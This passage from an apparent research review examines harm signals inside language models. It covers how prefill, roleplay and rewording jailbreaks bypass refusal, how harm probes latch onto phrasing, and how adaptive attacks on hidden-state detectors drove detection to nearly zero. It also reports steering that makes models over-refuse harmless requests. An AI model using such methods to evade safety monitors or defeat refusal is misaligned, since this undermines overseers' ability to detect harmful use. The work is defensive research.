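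All these figures are the best over many layers and strengths, and Chowdhury and colleagues measured them on the same requests that they used to compute the directions, so they treat the figures as exploratory. In a stricter experiment, they fixed the settings on one set of requests and measured the effect on another, although 230 of the 258 test pairs had appeared in earlier analyses of Llama. This time they steered against the average effect of adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the task instructions. Harmful compliance fell by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models.

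Scenario steering also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. Such indiscriminate refusal looks more like the effect of the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found than like a restored judgement of harm.

Replacement experiments on Llama-3.1 traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. Each layer has several such heads, which gather information in parallel. Replacing the three heads' outputs with outputs recorded without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56 points, and replacing comparable random groups of heads didn't reproduce the drop. Inserting the three heads' scenario outputs into runs without a scenario raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads can't produce the whole effect alone.

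Together, the edits are strong evidence that hidden states at the start of the reply control refusal under roleplay. They don't test the relay, because the team made every edit at the start of the reply. To show that the harm signal at the request drives refusal, researchers would have to change the signal there and check whether the later contrast and the answer also change.

### A prompt reading that cannot change

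In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged but begins the model's reply with a few agreeable words, and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026) studied this attack in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, mainly on four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered had an average score of 0.975 out of 1 on a harm probe at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Results were similar on the other three models.

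These numbers provide no evidence about whether the judgement is robust, because the reply comes after the prompt and cannot alter the prompt's hidden states. Kwon makes this point explicitly and notes that the reading is bit-for-bit identical with and without the attack. The reading would be just as stable if the signal were fragile or if the model never used it.

For the same reason, a detector that reads the prompt is immune to prefills, but it can still be affected by attacks that change the prompt. Kwon's probe also did worse on harmful requests phrased differently from its training examples.

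A weaker prefill was more informative, because the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The harm probe predicted which requests the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal. A stronger harm signal went with a somewhat higher chance of refusal, as expected if the signal influences refusal. But the sample is small, and the requests also differed in topic and severity, either of which could affect both the signal and the refusal.

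### Adding harm to the answer

Kwon tested the signal's influence by adding the harm direction to the reply's hidden states while the prefill was in place. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this restored refusal on 48% of 100 harmful requests, up from at most 7%. Random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the harm direction, restored refusal on 14% on average. When Kwon computed the harm direction from 200 separate requests and tested it on 100 new ones, it restored refusal on 42%, compared with 13% for the random control.

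The harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, but the control results varied widely around their average. Individual random directions restored anywhere from 0 to 60%, so at least one restored more than the harm direction did. Some of the restored refusals probably have nothing to do with harm.

Another control showed that refusal can return without restoring the harm signal. When Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful requests, refusal returned to 100%, but it also did so with the average for harmless requests. Either replacement broke the continuation, and the model then defaulted to refusing. Without the harmless version, the experiment would have looked like near-perfect evidence that restoring the harm signal restores refusal.

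The effect depended heavily on where Kwon added the harm direction. Adding it to the first half of the reply restored 42%, about as much as adding it throughout the reply, while adding it to the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. The effect almost vanished when Kwon changed only the words the model generated and not those the attacker had supplied. Adding the direction to the prompt alone had no effect. Adding it everywhere raised refusals of harmful requests to 58%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones to 40%, compared with 12% when Kwon changed only the reply.

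A broader edit worked better. Kwon averaged the hidden states of early replies with and without the prefill, and added the difference to attacked replies on new requests. Refusal rose to 74%, while a random direction of the same length restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 6 points. But the states without the prefill came from replies that were already refusals, so this result is stronger evidence about refusal than about harm.

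Kwon's work also shows that comparing directions can mislead. In an earlier analysis, the cosine between a harm direction and a refusal direction was about 0.1, and Kwon took this to mean that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew that interpretation because the model's refusals of harmless but alarming questions had distorted the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues reported a similar cosine from different data, but their conclusion is safer because reply inversion supports it independently.

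### The same attack on a model with no safety training

A prefill might suppress some safety mechanism, or the model might simply be continuing the text already in its reply. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from early reply tokens to the words the attacker supplied. In the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, the refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens had almost no effect.

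The key comparison was with the base version of the same model, which has no trained refusal for the prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening words still cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, blocking cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the control gave 66%. The model's dependence on the opening words therefore comes mostly from ordinary text prediction.

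Safety training added a small effect on top of a general one. When Kwon blocked the prefill's influence, the chat model shifted a larger share of the freed probability towards refusal words than the base model did. But the restored refusals didn't replicate cleanly in the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

This evidence suggests that a prefill gets its answer largely by bypassing the harm signal. That fits the view that the signal survives because the attack does nothing to weaken it. The evidence can't settle whether the signal would survive an attack designed to weaken it, since a prefill can't change the prompt.

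### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

If the harm signal survives because the model needs it to answer a harmful request, recognising harm should be hard to separate from producing it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by deleting some of the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it transforms hidden states.

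They first collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of each model. For every weight *w*, they then computed

importance = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. The product estimates the effect of deleting the weight. If it is negative, setting *w* to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The team selected the weights with the most negative scores, spared those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, equivalent to 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

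They then tested whether the models could still write harmful answers, identify harmful requests when asked, and explain the harm. The table shows each result before and after the deletion.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
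| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models nearly stopped producing harmful output but mostly kept their ability to recognize and explain harm. Llama's perfect score on harmful requests is partly misleading, because the model also began to call nearly a third of harmless requests harmful. The team had to supply the opening words of the replies to get these results. Without those words, the altered Qwen model refused 91% of the time to say whether a request was harmful.

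A control on factual knowledge makes the separation more convincing. Trying to delete the weights behind answers to trivia questions reduced both the model's knowledge and its ability to write harmful answers, so the method doesn't automatically find a separate set of weights for every ability.

Orgad and colleagues also showed the reverse separation for refusal, since deleting refusal weights left the models able to write harmful answers. In Llama, they found no set of weights whose removal damaged recognition without also damaging trivia answers and fluency. In Qwen, a more selective removal produced a model that called no request harmful yet still refused 81% of harmful requests. Because this model answered "no" every time, it may have lost its readiness to say "yes" rather than its ability to recognise harm.

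The study's main result is that a model can recognise harm without being able to produce it. An attack that erased the harm signal and still got a harmful answer would need a model that can produce harm without recognising it. The closest case in the study was a side effect of a method for removing refusal that deleted 2,600 times as many weights as the team's own method for removing refusal.

After that deletion, Qwen's answers scored 0.64 for harmfulness, but it called only 18% of harmful requests harmful, barely above its 12% rate for harmless requests. Its explanations were fluent but wrong, attributing the harm in one request to ambiguous wording and in another to high cost. Its trivia score fell only from 0.69 to 0.64, so general damage is unlikely to explain all of this. After the same deletion, Llama called 99% of harmful requests harmful, along with 63% of harmless ones.

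At least one model can therefore write harmful answers without being able to say accurately whether the requests are harmful. This is evidence against a tight link between producing harm and recognising it, although the deletion may have damaged the model's ability to report what it recognised. The team tested recognition only by asking the model. A probe on the altered Qwen model's hidden states might still have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though its verdicts no longer did.

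## Whether the readings track harm or surface features

Adversarial suffixes, personas and prefills leave the words of a harmful request unchanged, and the harm signal at the request mostly survives them. The signal often falls under persuasion, rewriting and code framing, which replace the words. This pattern could arise because the model judges harm or because the probe responds only to certain words and phrasings. If the probe responds only to wording, changes in the signal, or the lack of them, reveal little about the model's judgement.

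Probes learn whatever separates their training examples. Llorente-Saguer's two batches of prompts differed in closing punctuation, which was easy to remove. Differences in vocabulary and sentence form are harder to remove because they correlate with harm in most collections of prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that harm probes mostly learn these surface differences.

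### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues mainly read the hidden state at the last token in the last layer. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups, to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sets was above 98% for every combination.

They then tested the probes on other sets. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

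| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same sets as in training | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

Most of the errors were harmful prompts that the probes classified as harmless. The probes did worse on Llama with 70 billion parameters than on Llama with 8 billion, on both harmful sets.

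Grammatical form may explain part of the collapse. The prompts in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, while those in Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe could therefore do well in training by treating questions as harmful, then miss nearly everything in AdvBench. But the probes can't be relying on this rule alone, because they flagged few of the many questions in Dolly.

Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so these figures don't show how much the probe's ranking of prompts worsened. On the largest Gemma model, the ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and about 10% of the Dolly prompts. Those Dolly prompts must all have scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, which limits the AUC between the two sets to about 0.90. The actual AUC could be anywhere below that, so the probe could still rank the prompts fairly well or could rank them in reverse.

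Wang and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which never looks at the language model. It counts words and short word sequences, and scores a prompt by how much more common each one is in harmful training prompts:

score = Σ log [ P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless) ]

On familiar data, a classifier based on word counts was 84% to 100% accurate, and most combinations exceeded 95%, so word counts are enough to tell these sets apart. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on words, because two methods can both score near 100% for different reasons. But probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98%.

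### The same sentence with harmless content

To test the role of phrasing, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The new prompts were harmless, but the probes labeled only 8% to 37% of them as harmless, depending on the model and the data. The same probes classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly.

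GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions without changing their meaning. With the new sentence frames, most of them were classified as harmless, which the change in content alone had not achieved. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the AdvBench versions rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, and across the three models tested it recovered to between 83% and 100%.

This is strong evidence that these probes responded to phrasing, but the team reworded only the harmless versions. It didn't test whether the probes would still classify the harmful originals as harmful after rewording. If they did, content would matter as well; if not, phrasing would explain nearly everything. GPT-4o's rewording may also have made the prompts more like those in Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model wrote.

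Some of the swapped prompts may have been strange rather than plainly harmless. GPT-4o was told to substitute words that look or sound similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". But a few odd sentences would hardly explain false alarms on 63% to 92% of the prompts.

Alarming vocabulary also caused errors. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference on the swapped prompts, where accuracy on the smallest Gemma model stayed between 23% and 30%.

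The models may still have a harm signal despite these results. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the harmful prompts' sentence frames, so training didn't penalize the probes for relying on the frame. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the answers were 96.5% to 100% correct, including on the two harmful sets where the probes had failed. The information was evidently available to the models in some form, even if they only worked it out when asked. However, the reported answers cover only ordinary harmful and harmless sets, not the swapped prompts, so the models' answers might also depend on phrasing.

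### A high score from an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, using 39 copies saved at different stages. For each copy, they computed difference-of-means directions from seven categories of harmful prompts, with Alpaca as the harmless comparison. The directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the weights were still close to random.

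A model with random weights has learned nothing about harm or English, but it still gives different words different vectors, and traces of those vectors pass through its layers. If the harmful prompts share words that the harmless ones lack, the two averages will differ and the projection will separate the groups. On data like this, a trained model's AUC of 0.95 should be compared with the random model's AUC of about 0.9, not with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

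Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. The AUC of the early copies fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose as training went on, sooner for violence and privacy than for other categories, and was high again in the finished chat versions. The trained model's directions therefore carry over to new wording better than the untrained model's do.

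They also used the swapped prompts from Wang and colleagues, ranking the harmful originals against harmless versions in the same sentence frames. The near-random model's AUC was only 0.5 to 0.7 on these prompts, and AUC tended to rise with training. When they used the reworded harmless versions instead, early scores were high again, presumably because the two groups again differed in phrasing.

The improvement on swapped prompts and the collapse that Wang and colleagues found can both hold, because the improvement is in ranking and the collapse is in accuracy at a fixed threshold. Phrasing can push harmful and harmless prompts over the threshold while content still determines which score higher. In the toy example, the harmful prompts scored 6.4 and 9.2, and the threshold was 5.3. Suppose the harmless versions in the same frames all scored 6.0. The probe would flag all of them, so its accuracy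 on harmless prompts would be zero, but both harmful prompts would still score higher, for an AUC of 1.

Steering gives another reason to distinguish the early directions from the later ones. Directions taken from late in pretraining changed the finished chat model's refusals modestly, while those taken after chat training began changed them much more. An AUC near 0.9 at every stage would not show this difference. The comparison is imperfect because hidden states also reorganise during training. An early direction may fail to steer the finished model only because it no longer represents the same thing.

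### Alarming words without harm, and harm without alarming words

Kwon checked the probe from the prefill study against both surface features. The probe's training data came from AdvBench and Alpaca. On XSTest, the probe gave alarming but harmless prompts an average score of 0.21 out of 1 and unsafe prompts an average of 0.49. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79. About 12% of the harmless prompts exceeded the 0.5 threshold, a far smaller share than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used other models and mainly read the last layer.

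So the probe wasn't just detecting frightening words. But it scored harmful AdvBench prompts at 0.97, while unsafe prompts in XSTest's phrasing averaged slightly below the threshold. When Kwon trained the probe on harmful prompts from several sources, it caught more of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but false alarms on the harmless ones rose from 12% to 64%.

A second control compared four groups of 120 prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kwon sorted existing prompts by whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms:

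| Prompts | Harm score | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 0.98 | 100% |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 0.98 | 100% |
| Harmless, alarming | 0.23 | 59% |
| Harmless, plain | 0.04 | 8% |

Harmful prompts without the listed words scored as high as those with them, so the words don't explain the high scores. But both groups come from AdvBench and share a style of phrasing, so this comparison doesn't test whether the probe responds to phrasing. The probe's failures on XSTest also involved phrasing.

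The third row shows that refusals can depend more on surface features than the harm probe's scores do. The model refused 59% of the alarming but harmless prompts, even though the probe gave them a fairly low score. A study that used refusals as labels for harm would train its probe to reproduce some of this overreaction to words.

The result of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion experiment is harder to explain by wording, because adding their harm direction changed the model's stated verdict while the prompt stayed the same. A direction can still mix a causal harm signal with surface features of the prompts used to find it. The experiment shows that the model uses something in the direction, but it doesn't show how much that contributes to a given reading.

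### Neurons in place of probes

A harm detector can avoid learning the quirks of a training set if it is built without training. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a November study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons according to the text that activates them and what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

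These neurons beat a keyword search for alarming words, which they probably wouldn't do if they responded only to such words. Nobody fitted them to a contrast between two data sets, so they also can't have learned that one set contains questions and the other instructions. The trained classifiers' lead is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from this kind of shortcut.

Choosing neurons by the text that activates them can reintroduce surface features, since a neuron that fires on violent passages may be responding to violent words. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That makes neurons easier to label, but the label may describe a word rather than its meaning. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for a password-cracking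 tool named John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

Labelling a neuron, even when it is easy, also doesn't show what else the model represents. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises this kind of doubt about a similar argument by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. An active harm neuron is therefore better evidence that the model recognises harm than an inactive one is that it doesn't.

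### Pooling over more of the text

A reading from one token can reflect an accident of wording, so pooling readings over a longer stretch of text might help. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) show how erratic the scores of individual tokens can be. They trained harm probes on every token of their prompts and then listed the words that scored highest in other text. For a probe on weapons, "terrorism" came tenth, behind words including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the", which scored 0.94 out of 1.

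Averaging over a passage would dilute scores like these. Taking the maximum allows a single stray word to determine the result, which may be why that rule flagged every harmless prompt in Doda's test. Neither method solves the problem that Wang and colleagues found. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in phrasing throughout, an average over the whole prompt still reflects that difference.

### One harm direction or many

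Shah and colleagues' main purpose was to find out how many directions harm occupies. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hatred, on Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. They then stacked the 55 lists of weights and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the single direction that accounts for as much of the lists as possible, then the next best, and so on. The share of the first direction is

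share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

where each *σ* measures how much its direction accounts for. In all but one layer, the first direction alone accounted for at least 95%. By this measure, harm is very nearly a single direction.

Zhao and colleagues' figures for Qwen2 point the other way, with an average similarity of only 0.6 between one harm direction and the others, against 0.89 for refusal. The two kinds of measurement can be put on one scale. If *n* directions of equal length all have similarity *c* with one another, the first direction's share is

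share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*

With 55 directions, a similarity of 0.6 gives a share of about 61%, and a similarity of about 0.95 gives a share of 95%. Shah and colleagues' probes are therefore much more alike than Zhao and colleagues' directions.

The choice of harmless examples could explain much of this. Each of the 55 probes learned to distinguish a set of short harmful questions from Alpaca instructions. Any difference in style between the two therefore affects all 55 probes and appears in the decomposition as shared structure, even if it has nothing to do with harm. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes into one detector and tested it on HarmBench prompts and school maths problems, the average accuracy was only 0.65. This is a poor result for a direction that is supposed to capture harm in general, because harmful requests and maths problems are easy to tell apart.

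Maruyama and Pace also used Alpaca for comparison, but their seven directions stayed distinct throughout training. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs were fairly close together, while the privacy direction remained the furthest from the rest. The privacy and hate speech directions moved closer to the general direction when chat training began. The same broad arrangement appeared even in the near-random model, so some of the separation between categories must also come from vocabulary.

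A shared style can therefore make harm look more unified than it is, and topic words can make it look more divided. The best evidence that the division is real is causal and comes from Zhao and colleagues' steering test on hate, harassment and violence. The direction from the same category reversed the model's verdict much more reliably than the average direction did. These results fit a shared component with substantial category-specific parts better than they fit either one direction or a separate direction for every kind of harm.

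### What remains after removing a direction

Shah and colleagues ran another test relevant to any claim that the signal is gone. For each probe, they removed its direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes reached an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the originals. In the toy example, a new probe could not separate the prompts, because removing the harm direction leaves only one axis, on which the harmful prompts sit at 0.2 and 0.6 and the harmless ones at −1.0 and 1.8, and no single threshold divides them. Real hidden states still have thousands of axes after one direction is removed.

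The first probe would have detected almost nothing after the removal, and a researcher relying on it could easily have reported that the model no longer distinguished harmful prompts. The second probe may have detected another trace of harm or just another difference in style between the two sets of prompts. Its score of 0.87 doesn't show which, because it was measured on the same kind of prompts as the training data.

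Removing the directions for all 55 kinds of harm while the model ran hardly changed its behaviour. The share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 89% to 91%, but it should have fallen if the removal had erased the judgement behind refusal. The team edited only five layers, so the model may have recovered the information in other layers. Alternatively, refusal may never have depended on these directions.

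Subtracting a multiple of the dominant direction had a larger effect, which was again unexpected. It cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak on Llama from 94% to 50%, but made no difference on Qwen2, where the attack always succeeded. If the direction represented the judgement that leads to refusal, subtracting it should have made requests look less harmful and led to more harmful answers. The result makes more sense if the direction represents harmful content that the model would otherwise write about.

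### Claims that "the" signal has gone

Most reports of a lost harm signal rely on a single direction fitted to one set of prompts. An attack that changes the wording can lower the reading along that direction without affecting the model's judgement, and putting harmless requests through the same change tests for this. Suppose a rewriting attack lowered the toy example's harmful average from 7.8 to 4.0 and the harmless average from 2.8 to −1.0. A detector with the old threshold of 5.3 would miss typical attacked prompts, but the gap between harmful and harmless would still be 5.0. Chowdhury and colleagues made this kind of comparison for roleplay by placing harmful requests and their harmless partners in the same wrappers.

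If the gap closes as well, the loss may still be confined to one category or one direction. Zhao and colleagues found with their detector that an average direction can miss a category that a few dozen extra examples would recover. A new probe trained on prompts after the attack might also find the distinction along another direction. Research on unlearning, which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge, gives some reason to expect this. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, most unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A claim of erasure therefore needs evidence from many readings.

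Claims that the signal survived need the same controls. A suffix attack leaves every alarming word of the request in place, so a probe that had learned only those words would still score high at the end of the request. The direction from the near-random Olmo model would probably score high there too.

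## Attacks aimed at the harm signal itself

Attackers have deliberately lowered a model's harm readings by targeting its internal states, while the model still produced harmful output. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* for detectors that read the hidden states of Llama 2 and Vicuna. When attackers had full access to both the model and the detector, detection rates fell to nearly zero. Some ordinary jailbreaks also lower the signal, but only as a side effect. None of this establishes what happened inside the model when the reading fell.

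One of the detectors measures how closely the hidden state at the last token matches a refusal direction, so a low reading is weak evidence about harm. Another uses a small classifier to score harmfulness from the last few tokens in the final layer, and this score is closer to a harm signal.

The attack text came after the request, so it can't have changed the request's own hidden states. Any harm information in those states was still there, but both detectors read only the end of the prompt, a few tokens later. An attack that changes the request, or adds text before it, could alter those states.

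The team's own detector finds the harmless reference prompts nearest to a new prompt at each layer, and flags the new prompt if the pattern across layers is unusual. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% of attacks adapted to it. Information about harm may have survived in that pattern, or the detector may have reacted to the attack's odd text, since it learned only from harmless prompts and flags anything unusual. Adding similar text to harmless requests would test the second explanation.

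### Three explanations for a low reading

A read-out is the particular direction, layer and token that a probe uses. When an attack lowers a harm reading, there are three possible explanations:

- The read-out has moved. The hidden states still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the old probe no longer picks up the difference.
- The information is gone. The model marked the request as harmful at an early stage, but its later hidden states no longer carry the distinction.
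- The model never took the content as harmful. The attack changed how the model processed the request from the start, so the low reading is accurate.

The toy example, with harmful requests averaging (6, 5), harmless ones averaging (2, 2) and a threshold of 5.3, can show all three. Suppose the hidden state of a typical harmful request looks like this in a middle and a late layer:

| What happened | Middle layer | Late layer | Late score |
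|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | 7.8 |
| The read-out moved | (6, 5) | (2, 5) | 4.6 |
| The information is gone | (6, 5) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Never taken as harmful | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

In the second row, the attack lowers the first number to the harmless average and leaves the second unchanged. The score drops below the threshold, but a probe that used only the second number would give the same output as before. The last two rows are identical in the late layer, so they can't be distinguished from that layer alone.

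A late state of (2, 5) is also ambiguous. The second number might reflect danger, or only the topic, such as explosives. A model needs to represent the topic to write about it, whether or not it represents the request as harmful. Finding leftover information rules out complete erasure, but it doesn't show that the model still represents the request as harmful.

### What linear erasure means

Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a chosen property from hidden states, has an exact definition of what it would take for linear probes to find nothing. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues consider every predictor that, like a linear probe, applies weights *w* and a constant *b* to the hidden state *h*:

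prediction = *b* + *w* · *h*

A constant guess ignores *h* and gives every prompt the same prediction. Linear erasure means that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, where the loss is any convex penalty for wrong predictions. The penalties normally used to train linear probes are convex.

They prove that this happens exactly when the class means coincide:

mean(*h* | harmful) = mean(*h* | harmless)

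One half of the proof uses the convexity of the penalty, which makes the average penalty over a group at least as large as the penalty for the group's average output. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at the group's mean, so it can't do better on the real prompts than it would if every prompt sat at the mean of its class. If the two class means coincide, all the prompts would then sit at one point, and the predictor could give only one answer.

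For the other half, suppose the means differ. If we start with the best constant guess and add a small linear term in the direction of the difference between the means, the standard loss used to train probes falls, so a linear predictor can beat the constant guess.

The method Belrose and colleagues derive from this result first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the part along which the class means differ and undoes the rescaling. With two classes, this removes at most one direction, and it changes the hidden states as little as possible on average.

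Removing one direction is enough if that direction is the difference between the means. Shah and colleagues removed the direction given by a probe's weights, which usually isn't that difference, and found that a new probe worked almost as well. Unless the edit happens to make the means equal, the theorem guarantees that some linear predictor will still beat a constant guess.

### Linear erasure can leave plenty behind

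An attack might make the means coincide by moving only the harmful prompts. In the toy example, shifting both by (−4, −3) takes harmful A from (5, 4) to (1, 1) and harmful B from (7, 6) to (3, 3). The harmless prompts stay at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Both groups then average (2, 2), so a linear probe trained on these four prompts would learn nothing.

The distinction is still easy to recover, because the two numbers are equal in both harmful prompts and different in both harmless ones. A nonlinear probe could learn this rule. A later MLP could also compute it and put a linear difference back into the hidden states. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply their method to each layer in turn to remove a concept from a whole model.

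A linear score can still help distinguish harmful from harmless prompts when both groups have the same mean. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that AUC depends on how pairs are ranked, not on average loss. Suppose four harmful prompts score 3, 3, 3 and −1, and four harmless prompts all score 2. Both groups average 2, so a probe trained on these scores in the usual way would give every prompt the same output. But the AUC of the scores is 0.75, and a threshold of 2.5 classifies seven of the eight prompts correctly.

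Linear erasure is a property of a distribution, so a low score on one attacked prompt can't show it. Even many low scores aren't enough, because other harmful prompts could keep the harmful and harmless averages apart. To show even linear erasure, researchers would need to compare a large sample of attacked harmful prompts with a comparable sample of harmless ones, measured at the same layer and token. They would also need to repeat the comparison on new prompts, because equal means in one sample don't guarantee equal means in the next.

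### A gap that reappears within a topic

Erasure over all prompts can also hide a difference within each topic. In the shifted toy example, suppose the first number marks the topic, with 1 for fraud and 3 for weapons. The second number is 1 for the harmful fraud prompt and 3 for the harmless one, and these values are reversed for the weapons prompts. A linear probe fails on the four prompts together but works perfectly within either topic.

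He et al. found this kind of leftover information in image models. After they applied LEACE to chest X-ray data, an ordinary test suggested that the data predicted whether a patient had a chest tube no better than the diagnosis did. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

They also prove that some information must remain when a property and a task are associated. Their result carries over to harm and topic with a little algebra. Let *β* be the share of harmful prompts that are about weapons minus the share of harmless prompts that are. If harmful and harmless prompts have the same mean within each topic, then

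overall gap = *β* × topic gap

where the overall gap is the difference between the harmful and harmless means, and the topic gap is the difference between the means for weapons and other topics. If 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones are about weapons, *β* is 0.6. A topic gap of 5 then produces an overall gap of 3, even though nothing within either topic distinguishes harm.

If harm and topic are associated, an attack that leaves the topic linearly readable can't close both the overall gap and the gaps within topics. This matters for attacks that still get a harmful answer, because the model needs information about the topic to write one. If such an attack closes the overall gap, researchers should look for harm information within each topic.

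The argument is limited because the model might represent the topic nonlinearly, and a gap that remains within a topic may not be the model's own assessment of harm. Still, the argument makes a claim of complete erasure harder to believe when the only evidence is one probe trained across all topics.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful starting point is a set of matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic, both put through the same attack. Without attacked harmless requests, a new probe could score well just by recognising the attack. Four measurements on these pairs would then give different results:

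| Measurement under attack | The read-out moved | The information is gone | Never taken as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linear and nonlinear probes in late layers | Separate the pairs | Fail | Fail, or find only differences in content |
| Harm readings across layers and tokens | Still high somewhere late | High early, low later | Low throughout |
| The model's stated verdict | Harmful | Close to guessing | Harmless |
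| Steering along a new probe's direction | Changes the verdict | No direction to use | Little effect on the verdict |

The new probes need to work on topics and phrasings that weren't in their training data, for the reasons Wang and colleagues' tests showed. A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because a probe may fail if it is too simple or was trained on too few examples. Evidence that the information is gone therefore has to come from the failure of several kinds of probe that all work well on the same prompts without the attack.

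Probing across layers can show whether information formed and then disappeared or never formed. But old probes may miss a signal in early layers as easily as in late ones, so each layer needs its own new probe.

The model's stated verdict also needs a control. An attack that makes the model agreeable could make it say "yes" to any question, including whether a request is harmful. Asking both whether the request is harmful and whether it is harmless would expose this. A model may also be unable to report information that its hidden states still contain, so the verdict alone can't show that the attack erased the harm signal.

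Steering addresses the ambiguity of the toy state at (2, 5) by changing the second number and checking whether the model's verdict changes. If it does, the model uses that number to assess harm. If the number only lets a probe identify the topic, changing it should have less effect. Even a strong effect wouldn't show that the model had used the number in the attacked run.

### Attacks on vectors rarely carry over

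*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on a model's internal vectors mostly failed on other models, while attacks on its input text often worked on them too. An attack on one model's internal concept of harm may therefore not work on other models, even if they share that concept.

A simple case shows why this can happen even when two models do exactly the same thing. Suppose one model computes its output as *w* · *h*, and a second model represents everything in rotated coordinates but adjusts its weights to match. The two give the same output for every text, so an attack in words affects them equally. A change *δ* to the internal vector has these effects:

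first model: *w* · *δ*

second model: *w* · (*Qδ*)

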